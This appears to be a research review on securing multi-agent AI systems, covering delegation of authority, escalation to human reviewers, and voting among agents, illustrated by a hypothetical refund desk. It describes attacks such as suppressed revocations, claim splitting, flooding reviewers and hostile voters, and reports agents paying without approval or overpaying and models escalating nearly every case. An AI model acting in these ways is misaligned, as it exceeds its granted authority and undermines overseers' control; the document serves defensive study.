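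The researchers carried out 16 attacks of six kinds. A compromised provider could shut users out, admit users without checking their identity, leak private data, block changes to an agent, allow forbidden contacts, or prevent permitted ones. Blocking changes is especially dangerous because it can disable revocation. An owner could revoke a rogue agent and receive a confirmation, even though the provider dropped the request and the agent keeps running.

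The strongest repair runs copies of the provider on several machines and makes them agree on every operation. It needs 3*f* + 1 copies to withstand *f* compromised ones. For the most common type of request, it handled about 1% as many as the original. It may still suit a small group with a lot at stake, because it delayed a complete task by only about 2.5 seconds, while the models' reasoning took 8 to 34 seconds.

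Two cheaper repairs detect tampering instead of preventing it. One compares the provider's traffic with its database and kept about 95% of the original capacity. The other uses auditors who pose as ordinary users, and kept about 85%. An auditor might register an agent, revoke it and then try to contact it, which should fail. Suppose the auditor makes *m* checks every *δ* seconds, the provider tampers with a share *α* of requests, and a check notices tampering with probability *q*. Then:

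- Expected time to detection = *δ* / (1 − (1 − *αq*)^*m*)

If auditors make three checks every 15 seconds and never miss tampering in the requests they check, a provider that tampers with 30% of requests is caught after about 23 seconds on average. A provider that tampers with one request in a thousand is caught after about 83 minutes, and suppressing one important revocation in that time may be enough for the attacker. The formula also assumes that the provider can't tell auditors from other users. Neither auditing nor agreement among copies stops a compromised machine from leaking the data it holds.

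### Narrowing authority at each step

The main repair for delegation itself is attenuation, the requirement that authority can shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has software outside the model calculate each agent's permissions as the overlap between what the delegating agent holds and what the receiver's role allows:

- Permissions of the receiver = permissions of the delegator ∩ permissions of the receiver's role

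At the refund desk, the supervisor's request allowed reading and summarising. If the payment agent's role allows reading and paying, reading is the only action both allow, so the agent can't pay out the $180. But ordinary refunds are also harder to arrange, because the intake agent can't pass on a permission it lacks and would need permission to pay. Under this rule, an orchestrator must hold every permission it hands out, which makes it an attractive target.

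Attenuation can also go too far if the agents narrow the policy themselves. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which each agent passed on a policy that it could tighten but not loosen. This eliminated unauthorised actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of required tool calls and cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points, because the agents couldn't foresee what later steps would need. An alternative checked every call against the user's original request, which was stored outside the group. It blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and reduced unauthorised actions for every model, though not to zero. Both tests automatically approved any call that needed the user's confirmation.

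### Checking combinations and purposes

Attenuation doesn't prevent the combined harm that Chu warned of, such as a leak by an agent that is allowed both to read confidential files and to send email outside the company. Muruaga's system therefore records the whole session and blocks any action that would complete a combination on its list of forbidden ones. It also checks each action against a purpose the user declares at the start.

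Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 test instances, of which only 99 were chains of delegation. One set of tests inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so the result didn't depend on whether the attack could fool a model. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. The defence also cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. These results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In another collection of attacks, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

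The defence also stopped agents from completing some legitimate tasks. For agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of users' tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person giving that approval.

In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many further handovers may follow. A grant derived from another can't widen any of these. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so an orphaned sub-agent that resumes later can't send data anywhere.

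Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, leaked data in 38 of 45 test workflows containing injected instructions. With the DelegateGuard defence, they leaked data in 9. They completed all the matching workflows that contained no attack. In a scripted version of the test, a fixed list of permitted destinations stopped as many leaks as DelegateGuard. Ten other actions used a revoked permission or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, and the fixed list blocked none.

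### Harm within the authority granted

All nine remaining leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a check which ignores the content and volume of messages can't prevent such leaks. If a harmless comment and one containing a secret have the same sender, purpose, declared data and destination, the check treats them the same way. Since it has to allow the harmless comment, it also allows the one with the secret. In a related test, a filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

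Muruaga's system has a similar limit. In one collection of attacks, 60.4% of those that did direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only a single permitted action. Attackers can also spread a forbidden combination of actions over several sessions, much as the GTG-1002 hackers split harmful work into innocent-looking tasks. At the refund desk, a payment agent allowed to pay $180 could pay it on a false claim, and the customer who splits a $900 claim among five accounts starts five separate sessions.

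These systems also cannot correct a grant that is too broad from the start. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the initial grant, as someone might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded even though the enforcement worked as designed. Muruaga's system holds high-impact actions until a person approves them, which could catch some of these cases, but in the tests a program, not a person, made that decision.

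## How do escalation rules fail under attack?

Holding actions for human approval protects a group of agents only if the right cases reach the reviewer in time and the reviewer has the authority and attention to judge them. An attacker can undermine any of these conditions without gaining new permissions.

### When an agent should act and when it should ask

An agent that is unsure of a decision can act on it or escalate it. Escalating costs a reviewer's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, someone bears the cost of the error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this comparison into a rule. If *p* is the probability that the agent is right, it should act only when

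- (1 − *p*) × cost of an error < cost of a review, or equivalently
- *p* > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

Suppose a review costs the refund desk $6 and a wrong decision costs it $150. The threshold is then 1 − 6/150 = 0.96, so an agent should act only if it is more than 96% likely to be right. If it is 90% likely to be right, acting costs $15 on average, compared with $6 for a review.

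An overconfident agent can follow the escalation rule and still act when it should have asked for a review. If it is right 90% of the time but puts its chances at 97%, it will act, which costs the desk an average of $9 more per decision than a review would. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant overestimate has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, so five points of overconfidence lower a 96% threshold to 91%. Underconfidence also costs money, but an unnecessary review wastes at most $6, while acting on a decision that is certain to be wrong wastes $144.

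The formula assumes reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, a review is worth less, and the condition becomes *p* > 1 − cost of a review / (*d* × cost of an error). With reviewers who catch half the errors, the desk's threshold falls to 92%.

### Models differ in when they ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement or escalate it. Most prompts stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, which let the experimenters see how the escalation rate changed with accuracy.

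A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half its cases. When the prompt gave no costs, this was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate exceeded 100%, so they would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. At the refund desk, an agent with a threshold of 56% would accept an average loss of up to $66 to avoid a $6 review.

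The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of comments.

The experimenters then tried to correct the behaviour of two models, for a case in which an error costs four times as much as a review and the right threshold is therefore 75%. The table gives the share of correct choices between acting and escalating:

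| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| States the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allows more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better. After learning from worked examples of calculating expected cost from the stated accuracy, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training. But when the experimenters removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. It had learned to apply the formula but not to recognise its own mistakes. A desk that uses such an agent has to control where the probability comes from, because the threshold is meaningless if the claimant can influence that figure.

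These were small or older models making yes-or-no predictions, so the thresholds will soon be out of date. Even so, the differences within model families are another reason to repeat measurements after changing models.

### When the human arrives too late

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In one group, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard inquiries, while 345 workers in the other group handled all their chats themselves. A monitoring program escalated a chat if the request was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also step in unprompted. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 chats handled by the agent with similar chats handled entirely by people:

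| Escalation | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations here are converted from logarithmic estimates, which Wang and colleagues read directly as percentages.

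Workers made up for the agent's technical limits, though this lengthened the chat, but they rarely regained the goodwill of frustrated customers. Emotional escalations came later in the conversation than technical ones. After emotional escalations, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations, and did less to seek information or offer solutions.

The experiment randomised workers, not types of escalation. Customers in the emotional group were upset by definition, while the customers they were matched with may not have been, so some of the gap in ratings would probably have appeared regardless of who answered. Still, the results suggest that a trigger can pick out the right cases but fire too late to help, so delaying an escalation may be enough for an attacker.

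### Splitting

If a customer of the refund desk splits an $1,800 claim into nine claims of $200, the payment agent pays all nine without a vote. Unlike a Sybil attack, this works from a single account, because no rule adds up the refunds one customer has received.

Splitting can also happen without bad intent. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Each of three $90 purchases is within the first limit, but together they exceed the second, and nothing stops them unless some step keeps a running total. An amount can also grow after the check. In another of their examples, an insurer refers any account with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. An account passes with $210,000, a later document adds $75,000, and no step checks the total again.

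The usual fix is a cumulative limit. The desk could require a vote once a customer's claims over 30 days exceed $200. The total has to include payments still in the queue, because otherwise nine claims that arrive together would each be checked against a total of zero. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, counts pending amounts in its daily, weekly and monthly totals. However, it approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so the loosest policy sets the limit. AP2, another payment protocol, provides for cumulative budgets and a maximum number of repeat payments, according to *ActWithin* (2026).

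Cumulative limits inconvenience honest customers who return several cheap items in one month, and they send more cases to the assessors and the supervisor. Kurady and colleagues point out that such limits fail if one person uses several accounts. A patient customer can also wait for the total to reset, although collecting $1,800 under this limit would take eight months.

### Flooding

An attacker can also bury a doubtful claim under many others. If the agents flag 200 cases a day and the supervisor can review 40, the backlog grows by 160 a day and reaches 800 after five days. A new case then waits 20 working days if the supervisor takes cases in order.

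The attacker doesn't have to exceed the supervisor's capacity to do damage. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on agents, treats escalations as a queue with random arrivals and random review times. For a single reviewer, the average wait is

- *W* = (*λ* / *μ*) / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of cases that arrive per day and *μ* the number the reviewer can handle. With a capacity of 40 and an eight-hour day, the average wait is 36 minutes at 30 cases a day, nearly two hours at 36, and almost a full working day at 39. Nine extra claims a day would therefore be enough to make the supervisor too slow for urgent cases. Besanson calls an escalation ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action.

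### What overloaded reviewers miss

These calculations assume that the supervisor judges the fortieth case as carefully as the first. Most recent evidence on that assumption comes from people who supervise coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts. Only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

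Fatigue explains only part of this result, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic, meanwhile, was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. If the refund supervisor also caught only 13.6% of errors, the threshold for escalating would fall from 96% to about 71%. A $6 review would then be worth paying for only on decisions that the agent gets wrong about 29% of the time or more.

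*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, while the median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Written comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers habituated under a growing workload, but they did not measure code quality directly, and better code would justify more approvals.

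Interviews and incident reports both describe problems with human review. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts that did not make an action's effects clear contributed to 31.

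Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and of the 148 excessive actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked.

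*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the policy states. An operator can check for this by planting proposals known to be wrong, with their execution blocked, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Triage and reserved capacity

Triage sends only the riskier cases to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends triage for low-risk, reversible actions, along with a maximum load per reviewer. Above that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found in a simulation that escalating everything let more dangerous actions through than escalating a moderate share. The simulation shows the effect of assumed reviewer fatigue, but it doesn't measure how quickly real people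 tire.

The drawback of triage is that nobody reviews a dangerous case that the program marks as safe. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. The check also returns to manual approval if the agent makes no progress after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, so the user faces prompts again just when something may be wrong.

Reserving review capacity for the most important cases protects them from a flood of ordinary ones. Suppose the supervisor keeps 10 of the 40 daily reviews for claims above $5,000, and five such claims arrive each day. Those five can still get a decision the same day during the flood. But five reserved reviews go unused, so the backlog of other cases grows by 165 a day instead of 160. The supervisor can recover the difference by using the leftover reviews on other cases at the end of the day. The reservation fails if the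 attacker can file large claims too.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes giving each verified submitter an allowance and attaching a cost to any submission beyond it. This makes flooding expensive, but it also burdens honest people who have many cases to submit. Identity checks have limited capacity too, so a second queue can form in front of them.

### Misrouting

An escalated case can also end up with someone who lacks the authority to decide it. Suppose the intake agent asks an assessor to clarify an unclear $180 claim, as the rule sheet permits. The assessor replies that the claim looks fine, so the intake agent stops treating it as unclear and the payment agent pays it. One assessor has in effect decided a case that the supervisor should have decided.

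Kurady and colleagues use the term "authority creep" for a gradual version of this. In their example, an insurer must escalate any application with three or more irregularities. An application starts with four. One program resolves a mismatch between addresses, another removes a loss it takes for a duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy as minor. The program that routes cases then counts only one irregularity, so it doesn't escalate the application. Each program acts within its powers, but together they make a decision reserved for a human.

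The remedy is to recount from the original documents before routing the case. This requires the insurer to keep everything the programs discarded. Recounting also works poorly when the count depends on judgement, since a second language model may make the same mistake as the first.

A case can reach the right reviewer with important facts missing. In another example, an application contains five important facts, but after several rounds of summarising only one reaches the underwriter, who approves the application. Deciding again from the original application would catch the error, but would take nearly as much work as doing the job without agents. Kurady and colleagues constructed these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often they occur. Reviewers also need the right incentives, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval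 should give it.

### Stalling

A case can still get stuck after it reaches the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor asks for a photograph of a broken bicycle, but the request never reaches the intake agent. The supervisor then waits for the photograph while the intake agent waits for a decision. Safety holds because the desk makes no forbidden payment, but liveness fails because the case is never decided. Some runs of a meeting-scheduling experiment hung in a similar way while agents waited for a principal.

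Other agents don't wait when they should. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested agents at simulated banks where certain payments needed approval through a queue. Across nine tasks, Gemini 4 Argon broke this rule in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61, and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. Of these 41 violations, 31 were payments without prior approval, and the rest were for the wrong amount. In one case, Gemini read that a request was still pending and transferred $51,800, although it had approval for only $43,650. So even with recent models, the payment software itself has to block such transfers. An approval queue also doesn't help if no agent raises the case. In an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, no warning reached a human.

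A rule that sets a deadline must also specify what happens when the deadline expires. Besanson requires the system to refuse the action. In one of his examples, the system denies a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager responds within ten minutes. If the refund desk instead paid claims when time ran out, the flood described above would lead it to pay about 160 unreviewed claims a day.

Refusing those claims protects the shop's money, but it also lets an attacker block honest customers by filling the queue. For some actions, such as revoking a rogue agent's access, refusing is dangerous. The desk therefore needs a separate default for each kind of action. For a large refund, it could hold the money and pass the claim to a second person with the authority to decide, though the shop would have to pay for someone to be available.

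## How do voting and consensus rules fail under attack?

An organisation can reduce the work of its human reviewers by having several agents vote on a case. The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are right more often than wrong and err independently, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. A hostile voter violates the first condition, and agents can violate the second without any attacker if they make the same mistakes.

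### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose each of the refund desk's five assessors judges 80% of claims correctly and errs independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three assessors are right:

- 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

A hostile assessor that always votes for the wrong decision leaves four honest ones, three of whom must be right.

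| Assessors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest, independent errors | 94.2% |
| Five honest, always err together | 80.0% |
| Four honest with independent errors, one hostile | 81.9% |
| Three honest with independent errors, two hostile | 51.2% |

One hostile voter removes most of the vote's advantage over a single assessor, and two make it little better than a coin toss. The desk's yes-or-no vote is strategy-proof, but that doesn't protect it against a voter that sincerely wants the wrong result.

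Requiring four approvals instead of three would cut the chance that the desk pays an unjustified claim from 18.1% to 2.7% when one hostile assessor votes to approve. But if the hostile assessor votes to reject, the change would raise the chance that the desk rejects a justified claim from 18.1% to 59.0%. The desk has to decide which attack would harm it more.

### Errors that agents share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real models are from independence. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation *φ* between two models' errors into a number of independent votes:

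- Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent voters of the same ability. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

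Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed on many of the pairs. But where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for exam-style questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

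Voting cannot select the correct answer if no voter gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test. An attacker who finds a mistake that many models share may win several votes with a single false claim.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

A hostile voter can also send conflicting votes to different agents. Suppose assessors A and B approve a claim while C and D reject it. The hostile assessor, E, sends an approval to the payment agent and a rejection to the intake agent. The payment agent counts three approvals and pays, while the intake agent counts three rejections and tells the customer the claim has failed.

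Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem for computers in the early 1980s. They proved that, without signed messages, *n* participants can be sure of agreeing despite *f* Byzantine ones only if

- *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

The bound follows from how groups of voters overlap. Since *f* participants may never answer, the group must be able to decide with only *n* − *f* votes. Any two sets of *n* − *f* voters share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If this overlap is larger than *f*, it includes at least one honest voter, who told everyone the same thing, so two opposite decisions can't both collect enough votes. The condition *n* − 2*f* > *f* is the same as *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

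Five assessors can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member if every decision needs four matching votes. In the example, neither side would reach four, so the desk would make no decision instead of two contradictory ones. The desk would need seven assessors to tolerate two Byzantine members. It could also send all votes to a single program that publishes one count, but then every decision would depend on that program.

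### Why the guarantee transfers badly to language models

The theorem guarantees only that honest participants agree, so they may agree on a wrong answer. It also assumes that an honest participant follows the protocol exactly, whatever it receives. An AI agent that reads the reasons behind a vote may be persuaded by a false one, so an attacker can gain supporters during the discussion. An agent may also miscount the votes in one run and not in the next, so the operator cannot be sure how large *f* is.

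Agreement becomes hard to define when agents vote in prose. One assessor may recommend "a partial refund" and another "a refund minus delivery", and someone has to decide whether these are the same vote. Sharing a model causes a more serious problem, because the bound limits the number of faulty agents however they became faulty. If one misleading document fools five copies of a model, all five are faulty, and the group can tolerate only one.

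An operator can avoid some of these problems by letting ordinary software run the protocol and count the votes, while each agent only picks an option from a fixed list. This doesn't make the agents' judgements independent.

### Groups that stall

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could agree on a number among themselves. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it sent the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Without attackers, a short program could solve this task in one round by choosing the smallest starting number.

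In 600 runs without attackers, the agents succeeded only 41.6% of the time. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The larger model also succeeded less often when the agents were warned that some of them might be hostile (59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning), although every agent was honest.

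The experimenters then added one to four attackers to eight honest copies of the larger model, with 25 runs per setting. Even one attacker made successful runs much rarer. Most failures were stalls, and the groups seldom settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule helps explain the stalls. In a group of twelve with four attackers, stopping takes eight votes, so if the attackers never vote to stop, a single hesitant honest agent can keep the run going. These attackers were weaker than Byzantine ones because they had to send everyone the same message.

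Stronger models agree more easily, but an insider can still disrupt them. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three honest GPT-4o agents and a fourth agent started at random points on a line from 0 to 20. The honest agents had ten rounds to gather at one point. They succeeded in 95% of runs when the fourth agent was harmless, in 86% when it was prompted to prevent agreement, and in 83% when the researchers had trained it to choose disruptive positions. With 500 runs per condition, the drop from 95% is clear, but the difference between the two attackers could be due to chance.

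Sun and colleagues also gave the honest agents different personalities. With two stubborn agents and a suggestible one, the trained attacker cut the success rate from 96% to 70%. When the third agent was neutral instead, the rate rose from 82% to 96% with the attacker present. These figures are rough because each mixture had only 50 runs, but a tester who tried just one mixture could badly misjudge the danger.

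At the refund desk, a stalled vote would presumably go to the supervisor as an unclear case. An insider too weak to win votes could therefore still fill the supervisor's queue by stalling them.

### Filtering out hostile answers

Some systems give more weight to answers from agents that report high confidence, so a hostile agent can gain influence by claiming to be certain. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to *F* of the answers it scores below its own, where *F* is the number of unreliable neighbours it has to withstand, and revises its answer using the rest.

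One experiment tested the method on 100 mathematics problems, using groups of four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one attacker. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 78% to 79% of the problems, compared with 38% to 49% under a confidence-weighted method. With four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers on a set of competition problems, the tested method scored 93.3% and the confidence-weighted one 10.0%. Three attackers among seven agents is more than the classical bound allows, but the tested method doesn't guarantee that all honest agents end up with the same answer.

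On the competition problems, a vote without any discussion would have done at least as well as the method. Each copy of GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every problem before the agents exchanged answers, so the correct answer would have won each vote by four to three. The discussion also took 91 model calls per problem instead of seven. Discussion was more useful to weak agents. On a larger set of mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

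In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A series of hostile leaders can waste many rounds, and voters may accept a mediocre proposal even when another agent has a better one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) removes the leader. Worker agents answer separately, and evaluator agents score every answer. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a minority of extreme scores can't move far. Because messages are signed and arrive within a known time, the system needs only an honest majority of evaluators.

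This design got 71 of 100 questions right, against 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules. Jo and Park calculated the leader-based results by assuming where the leader's proposal would rank among the answers and scoring that answer, without running the rules themselves. They tested resistance to hostile evaluators on a single question, where eight honest evaluators withstood up to six hostile ones but not seven. The honest evaluators also disagreed widely on that question, giving one correct answer scores from 19 to 100.

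### The lone dissenter and the lone liar

Both defences assume that an agent can recognise a good answer, but sometimes no agent can because each has only part of the evidence. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that all members know favour the wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are each known to only one member.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such a test, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes with groups of Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with groups of the other models, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

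The agents seem to struggle mainly with sharing what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a similar gap across 15 models and 65 tasks, where groups reached 30.1% accuracy and single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. When GPT-4.1 agents had to disclose everything at the start, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%.

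Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model how a correct minority disappears. Let *c* be the share of disagreements in which an agent states the majority's answer instead of its own. Let *a* be the share of those cases in which its private answer changes too, and *γ* the net rate at which open dissent moves agents to the right answer. A small correct minority can then grow only if

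- *c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is 55%. Above that limit, the minority shrinks and the group settles on the wrong answer. In tests with nine models, telling agents to answer honestly made discussion more useful, and telling them to value cohesion made it less useful. Models that reason before answering stayed above their limit under every instruction. They spoke up more often, but they also adopted the majority's view more readily.

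Anthropic's other experiment tests the opposite weakness. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could notice when a report contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models, smaller members of the Claude family, fell to 62%.

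A lone member with the decisive fact and a lone liar look the same to the rest of the group, because each contradicts everyone else. Agents that become more sceptical of outliers will resist the liar but also ignore the correct dissenter, while more trusting agents will listen to both. Anthropic concludes that no single setting for trust can fix both failures. Li and colleagues found that the best setting also depends heavily on the model. When they told one agent in a group of four to dissent, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% in GPT-4.1 groups but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

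Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's experiments, so better judgement can ease the conflict. A rule can also have agents look for evidence outside the vote. If one assessor objects that the customer never sent the bicycle back, the desk can check the warehouse record before anyone votes, so it doesn't have to decide how far to trust lone objectors in general.

### Mixed models and private votes

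In Kohli's panel, using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors, which correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies did not solve the problem either, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026).

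Choosing models by their behaviour works somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability. An operator can run this comparison without knowing any correct answers. But these studies measured mistakes made without an attacker, so they don't show whether a text written to deceive one model would also deceive a different one.

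Private voting keeps the first votes from influencing the rest. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), the answer that got the first vote won 54.1% of the time when agents couldn't see the running count and 67.8% when they could. *POIROT* (2026) had agents vote on which part of a system had caused a failure. When agents read one another's self-assessments before voting, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0–39% to 30–79%, depending on the model and test. In one test the individual votes became more accurate, but the group's decision did not.

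A private vote can't reveal facts that only one agent knows, so the agents still need to talk. Li and colleagues tried a rule under which each agent shares one or two facts per round and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarise the evidence and vote. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others, and a liar could use the same rounds to introduce false facts. The refund desk could vote privately before and after such an exchange and send a claim to the supervisor if the majority changed, though the supervisor would then have more cases to review.

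### Verified identities and track records

Verified identities stop one attacker from voting under several names or inventing witnesses, like the fake corroborators in a Microsoft exercise, but they don't stop a genuine member from turning hostile or an attacker from acquiring genuine votes, as one did at the cryptocurrency project Beanstalk.

Weighting votes by past accuracy does little about shared errors. In Kohli's panel, it raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. It also gives attackers a reason to behave well until their votes carry more weight. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ten agents solving a geometry problem, in which three trusted agents submit the same wrong answer and the other seven are right. If each trusted agent has a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7. At the refund desk, an assessor could build up a record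 of accuracy on $300 claims and then exploit it on a $5,000 claim.

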